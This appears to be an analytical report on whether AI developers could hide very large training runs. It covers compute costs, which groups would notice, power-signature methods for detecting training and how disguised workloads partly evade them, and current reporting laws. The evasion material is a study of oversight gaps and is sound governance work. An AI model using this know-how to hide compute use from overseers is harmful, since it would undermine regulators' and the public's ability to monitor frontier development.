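If Anthropic stopped all its other research, its research chips could perform 1.1 × 10^28 operations in 90 days, three times what even the informed outsider expects, without customers noticing. Shutting down its business as well would add only another 37%, because so few of its chips serve customers. At OpenAI, where perhaps half the chips serve customers, a complete shutdown would double the largest possible run.

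The cost does rule out a large secret training run for a company that insists on keeping most of its research going. If Anthropic kept two-thirds of its research chips on their current work, a run three times the expected size would need 2.3 million more chips. Only 1.3 million chips serve all its customers, so the run would be close to impossible at any price.

Most of the chips a training run takes from outside Anthropic's research pool don't have to come from paying customers. In the central estimate for Run B, only a quarter of them come from subscribers.

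Outsiders can't easily judge whether a company would gain less from a secret training run than it would lose in revenue. They can estimate the lost revenue fairly well, but not the gain, which depends on what executives believe, for example about whether a short lead would last.

Ordinary shareholders of Anthropic couldn't stop an expensive training run, and the trust that chooses most of the board might not be able to either. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If they wanted the run, investors' objections would matter mainly through the share price.

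### Who would notice, and how soon

A company might accept the cost and still be unable to keep the run secret. Suppose Anthropic starts Run B on January 1, 2027, moves chips from customers as in the central estimate, and finishes at the end of March. The table shows roughly when different groups would see signs of the run.

| Who | When | What they would see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
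| Employees | Before the run starts | Research teams lose a third of their chips | A change of priorities, or an ordinary large run |
| Cloud landlords | Within hours or days | Power use typical of training at sites that used to serve customers | Batch jobs, or tests of new equipment |
| Customers | Within days | Lower usage limits, slow answers, delays for new accounts | A surge in demand, or a fault |
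| Rivals | Within weeks | New customers who complain about Anthropic's limits | The rival's own product improved |
| Investors | Late April or May | Slower growth and more spending on research | Weaker demand, or lower prices |
| European Commission | By mid-January, if Anthropic gives the required notice | A model above the reporting threshold | Any other large run |

Free users would lose half their use and subscribers about a fifth, so many would complain, but their complaints wouldn't reveal the reason. When Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits and outages in the spring of 2026, Axios attributed them to demand that had outgrown the company's servers. According to an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, a company short of chips has to limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive capacity. A company that had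 moved its chips to a training run would do the same things.

The timing of tight usage limits would help to identify their cause. A surge in demand strains capacity most at the busiest hours, and most faults last hours or days. Diverting chips to a training run ties them up around the clock for weeks, so customers might face tight limits even at night. Limits should also loosen after a large new site opens. In May 2026, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on most paid Claude Code plans the same day it announced its deal for SpaceX's chips. If a similar site opened and the limits didn't change, Anthropic might be keeping the chips for itself, although a backlog of customers could also absorb them.

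Public traffic data would miss most of this. OpenRouter's figures showed the effect of the June 2026 withdrawal within a week or two, but OpenRouter mostly carries requests from developers who pay for what they use. Anthropic would limit its subscribers rather than those developers.

Rivals and analysts know more about how many chips a company has than about what it does with them. Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's fleet mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch's possible explanations include cheaper chips and growth late in the year. Neither figure would change if Anthropic moved a million chips from customers to training, because it would still rent the same chips and have the same power capacity.

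Cloud companies are much better placed to notice a secret training run because they run the data centers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted by Forlini, that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic but have also invested in it, so they have reasons both to watch closely and to keep quiet. They may learn less in the future because Anthropic plans to lease a growing share of its computing through its Anthropic Direct program, in which other partners provide and manage the data centers.

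Investors would learn last, because quarterly accounts come out weeks after the quarter ends, and they might misread what they saw. When Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, it didn't include full accounts for the third quarter, which had ended 26 days earlier. Some observers suspected concealment, but Mowshowitz thinks the company couldn't prepare the accounts in time.

In this example, first-quarter sales would be roughly a tenth lower than otherwise. Anthropic's growth had already slowed far more than that in the third quarter of 2026, for reasons that analysts still dispute. Gross margin on the existing fleet would even rise, from about 82% to 85%, because moving 240,000 chips out of serving would lose only $1.1 billion of sales while shifting about $0.8 billion from the cost of serving customers to research. An investor could easily attribute that rise to better software.

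Employees would be the first to know about a secret training run, and far too many people would know for it to stay secret reliably. Researchers who lost chips to the run, though, might see only that another project had priority, which happens at every large developer.

### Detecting training from its electricity use

Several studies from 2026 suggest that a landlord or inspector could use physical measurements to tell training from serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that serve customers handle requests that arrive at random, so they share no such rhythm.

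Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed software that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the software needed five minutes of readings, taken at least twice a second, from a single meter for the whole site. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised a false alarm for 1% of sites serving customers.

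Detection methods that measure closer to the chip have been tested on real hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took five-second recordings from the power supplies of chips running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their method distinguished training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't seen. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already report. Kimpson and colleagues found that this method was 98.2% accurate, but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised workloads.

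Disguising a run also seems expensive. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. In small-scale tests, the disguises that worked best nearly doubled the computing needed or increased it even more. If the same held for Run B, hiding it would add at least $5 billion of computing, more than the central estimate of $4.1 billion for the cost of the diversion itself.

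These results are promising, but none of the studies tested a site-wide meter on a real data center, because such measurements are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that ordinary work, such as large batch jobs, can have a rhythm like that of training. An alarm would justify questioning the company but wouldn't prove that it was training a model.

A detector would also work least well at research sites, which are the most likely source of a surprise run. If a site that normally serves customers starts training, the change stands out. But a research site trains models every day, so its meter would give an alarm whether the company was running fifty small experiments or one enormous run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the difference between training and serving may become less clear as developers use more computing to answer each request. Reinforcement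 learning, which is mostly inference, already blurs it.

A company could instead prove that it isn't doing a large run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that operators keep a register of all their workloads, and that a data center trusted by both sides repeat some of them to check the register. The company would have to account for enough chip-hours that the rest would be too few for a large run. If OpenAI has 7 million H100-equivalents, Run A uses 2.3% of them over 90 days, so OpenAI would have to account for nearly 98% of its chip-hours to rule it out. Ruling out Run B would take 77%. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that produce signed records of their work, which would make such a register harder to fake.

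### What companies must report

The European Union's AI Act is the only current rule of the four considered here that requires notice of a run while it is under way. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations or the developer learns that it will. Run A would pass that threshold in less than two days and Run B in less than five hours, and the company would know beforehand that both runs would pass it.

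The notice wouldn't reveal that a run was surprisingly large, however, because the company only has to show that the model is above the threshold, which is a fiftieth of the size of Run A. The notice also goes to the Commission, not the public. And the duty applies to companies that offer models in the EU, so a company that planned to use a model only internally could argue that it had nothing to report.

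California's SB 53 covers any company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the law requires written safety frameworks, public disclosures and reports of safety incidents. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the law left out many stricter requirements from an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, including some that would have applied before training. A company therefore doesn't have to tell California that it has started a large run.

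SB 53 protects employees who raise safety concerns, as the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* explains. That could encourage someone to report a dangerous run, but an employee who revealed a run only because it was large might not have the same protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to match California's law more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to file a statement of their owners and contact details and renew it every two years. The statement doesn't list training runs. A developer must publish a report on each new model by the day of the model's release, but giving others access only for testing doesn't count as a release.

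The New York law comes closest to covering a secret model in its rules on internal use. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. If Anthropic finished Run B in March and used the model for its own research, the state might learn of it a few months later. A model still in training might not appear in the summary. The developer must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but a large run is not in itself an incident.

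The US government relies on developers to disclose models voluntarily. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a framework in which developers can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Officials could therefore learn of a model during training, but only if its developer chose to approach them. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered by testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, so the size of the training run doesn't affect whether a model is covered. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

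The previous administration required companies to report training runs above a size threshold, and the rule would have covered both Run A and Run B. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Governments have also been slow to get access to models that were publicly known. PPC Land reports that around June 1, 2026, the European Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, which had launched in April.

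### Which companies the cost would stop

The cost argument against a secret run is strongest when a company depends on revenue from customers and would have to take chips from them for months. It does little to rule out secret runs at companies with other income or plenty of research chips. The table applies the argument to both reference runs at the end of 2026, each lasting 90 days.

| Developer | Does the cost make Run A implausible? | Does the cost make Run B implausible? |
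|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, 5% of its research pool is enough | Only if it protects most of its research: $4.1 billion if it gives up a third, $27.3 billion in the high case |
| OpenAI | No | Probably not: at most around $5 billion, and perhaps nothing if it has idle chips |
| Google DeepMind | No | No: about a third of its likely fleet, and Google has many other chips |
| Meta | No | Probably not: about half of its likely fleet, but few of those chips serve paying customers |
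| SpaceXAI | No | Partly: it might have to take chips back from tenants who pay well |
| State-backed developer | No | No: only the supply of chips limits it |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are rough. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the computing power of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division also tripled in 2026, DeepMind would have about 4.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year and Meta's division would have about 3 million.

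Google could hide a large run more easily than any other company in the table. It owns its data centers, so no landlord would notice it, and it has advertising income to cover the loss. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business. If it held back 1.6 million new chips from that business for 90 days and lost $2.10 an hour on each, Run B would cost it $7.3 billion. That is about 1% of the nearly $700 billion that Axios expected the largest cloud companies together to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

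Outsiders would also struggle to notice a change in how Google divides its chips. Epoch's 90% interval for the size of DeepMind's fleet at the end of 2025 is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents wide, almost as many as Run B needs. Cloud customers might complain of shortages, but they did so in 2026 anyway. When Google limited Meta's use of Gemini in June, the explanation was a lack of capacity, and a cut to make room for training would have looked the same to outsiders.

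Meta's feeds and advertising used about half of its AI computing in mid-2025, according to outside estimates that Epoch cites. Moving chips from advertising to a training run could be very expensive, but moving them from Meta's AI assistants would cost little revenue, so the cost argument applies to only some of its chips.

Outsiders might get a warning before SpaceX began Run B, which is true in few other cases. Epoch reports that SpaceX aims to expand its Colossus 2 site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The whole site could then finish the run in about 103 days, but Anthropic rents part of it and would get 90 days' notice before losing those chips. Anthropic would then have to tell its investors if the loss threatened its business.

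A state-backed developer may have no revenue to lose, or its government may make up the loss. Its limit is the number of chips it can get. Run A would cost $550 million, far more than either MiniMax or Z.ai reported spending on research computing in its 2025 accounts. A government could still pool the chips of several companies. Their customers would notice, but a government that wanted the model badly enough could compensate the companies or order them to comply.

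Whether the cost rules out Run B depends on how quickly Anthropic wants the model. It would need a strong reason to give up about $13 billion in revenue to finish in 60 days. If it took 125 days and used only research chips, its customers, landlords and investors would see little unusual. From the lost revenue alone, an outsider could safely assume only that Anthropic wouldn't finish Run B within two months.
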